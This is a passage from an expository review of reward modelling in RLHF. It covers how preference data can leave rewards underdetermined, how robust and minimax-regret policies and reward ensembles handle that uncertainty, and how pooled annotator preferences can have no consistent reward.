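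Whether such disagreements lead to different language models is harder to establish. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) comes close to testing this. It trained copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models and found that the more accurate reward models did not always produce the better language models. But these reward models had learned from different pairs of answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of choosing between rewards that fit the same preferences.

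Some of the ambiguity is about what the annotators valued. If the better answers in the data are usually longer, a reward for length may predict the choices almost as well as a reward for quality. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a reward is underspecified, the behaviours it encourages depend on the training data and the language model's tendencies.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues try to separate quality from features such as length and flattery. Their reward model divides its internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second component predicts preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part the information that would make those predictions accurate. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better language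 models on mathematics and dialogue. Their method adds an assumption about which information the reward needs. If length and quality always occurred together in the comparisons, the data could not show which to keep.

### Policies that allow for the ambiguity

A developer can also choose a policy that allows for uncertainty about the reward. In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed a pessimistic method for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The learner considers all the weights that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best ones, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. They proved that when the comparisons cover the answers a good policy would give, this method can succeed where training on the best-fitting weights alone fails.

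Pessimism accounts for both sampling error and partial identifiability. More comparisons narrow the range of possible weights for features that differ between the compared answers. But if no compared pair differed in the use of tables, the weight on tables could lie anywhere within the assumed limits, however many comparisons the learner had. The pessimistic policy would then avoid tables, even if people would like them. Because the shift is unknown, the learner also has to measure returns relative to some baseline answer.

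An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately. The developer averages their scores and may also subtract a penalty where they disagree. If the models learn from different samples of comparisons, their disagreement reflects sampling error. If they learn from the same data with different random starting values, their disagreement can reveal answers whose reward the data do not determine. But models built on the same language model may all give an unfamiliar answer the same wrong score, leaving no disagreement to reveal the error. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that ensembles make reward models more robust but do not remove every exploitable blind spot.

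Wang and colleagues instead minimise worst-case regret. For each prompt, they start with the learned scores r̂ and assume that the true rewards differ from them by at most δ in total across all answers. They first define the possible rewards more generally, as a set of probability distributions over rewards, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Because return is linear in the reward, only the average reward under each distribution matters, so this set reduces to the simpler one.

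In the worst case, a single answer i is better than its score by the full δ. The largest regret of a policy π is therefore

δ + max(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ,

where the maximum and the sum run over answers. The best policy has a threshold t. Every answer that scores above t, apart from the top one, receives probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ, and the top answer receives the rest. Suppose three answers score 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 1. The threshold is 0.4, so the second answer receives 40% and the first 60%.

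| Rule | Probabilities of the three answers | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the learned score | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maximise the lowest return | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The simple shape of the set means that minimax regret, which is often hard to compute, can be computed exactly for each prompt. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical version samples a group of them and adds a bonus to their scores. The bonus is larger for answers with high scores and low probabilities. The allowance δ grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is probably less reliable far from that point.

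Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They measured the results with a larger reward model, which agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the greatest improvement each method reached during training, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that maximise the learned score.

| Method | Greatest improvement |
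|---|---|
| Robust regret with a growing allowance | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Robust regret with a bonus for one answer per group | 1.17 |
| Ensemble average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case return | 0.79 |

The ensembles and the worst-case return did worse than ignoring the uncertainty, so caution can make results worse. The best result depends partly on information that a developer may lack, because Wang and colleagues used the larger reward model to set the initial allowance and tune other settings, as well as to measure the results. The larger model is also only a substitute for human judgement.

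The robust-regret method can protect against any error within its allowance, δ, whatever the cause. It does not distinguish sampling error from partial identifiability, because it uses a set of rewards around the learned scores instead of the feasible set. It allows an answer's score to be wrong by up to δ, whether annotators compared that answer a thousand times or never saw it. With unlimited comparisons, a developer could rule out errors in the relative rewards of the compared answers, but the method has no rule for doing so.

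### When no reward fits the preferences

Pooling the choices of many annotators can create the opposite problem, where no reward function fits the choices and the feasible set is empty. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers. Annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time. This can happen even if each annotator has a consistent ranking, because different groups may rank the answers differently.

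Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log odds of preferring one to the other. Each step around the cycle would therefore have to lower the reward by log 2. After three steps, the first answer's reward would have to be 3 log 2 below itself, so no reward fits.

The feasible set can be empty even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose half the annotators give three answers rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The pooled annotators prefer the first answer to the second 62% of the time, the second to the third 62% of the time, and the first to the third 69% of the time. A reward that fits the first two percentages predicts 72% for the third.

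A learner can make the feasible set non-empty by allowing some error in the predicted percentages. In the example with indifferent annotators, an error of about 1 percentage point is enough. The cycle requires at least 17 points, and at 17 all three answers must have equal rewards. The smallest error that works therefore indicates how badly a single reward represents the annotators.

Dong and colleagues study how this problem depends on the features that a reward model can detect. They divide the model's excess prediction error into a part that comes from treating different answers as identical and a part that comes from preferences no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more disagreements. They also prove a similar result for DPO. In tests on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the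 total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

Adding features to a reward model cannot make its best possible fit worse, because the reward need not depend on them. Any increase in the total error must therefore come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the reward. In the three-answer cycle, a model that cannot distinguish the first answer from the third does best by giving all three the same reward, and so does a model that can distinguish them all. The two models have the same total error, but it divides differently into its two parts.

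When no reward fits, the training method determines how the annotators' preferences are combined. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how well it does on average against the others. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included in the comparisons.
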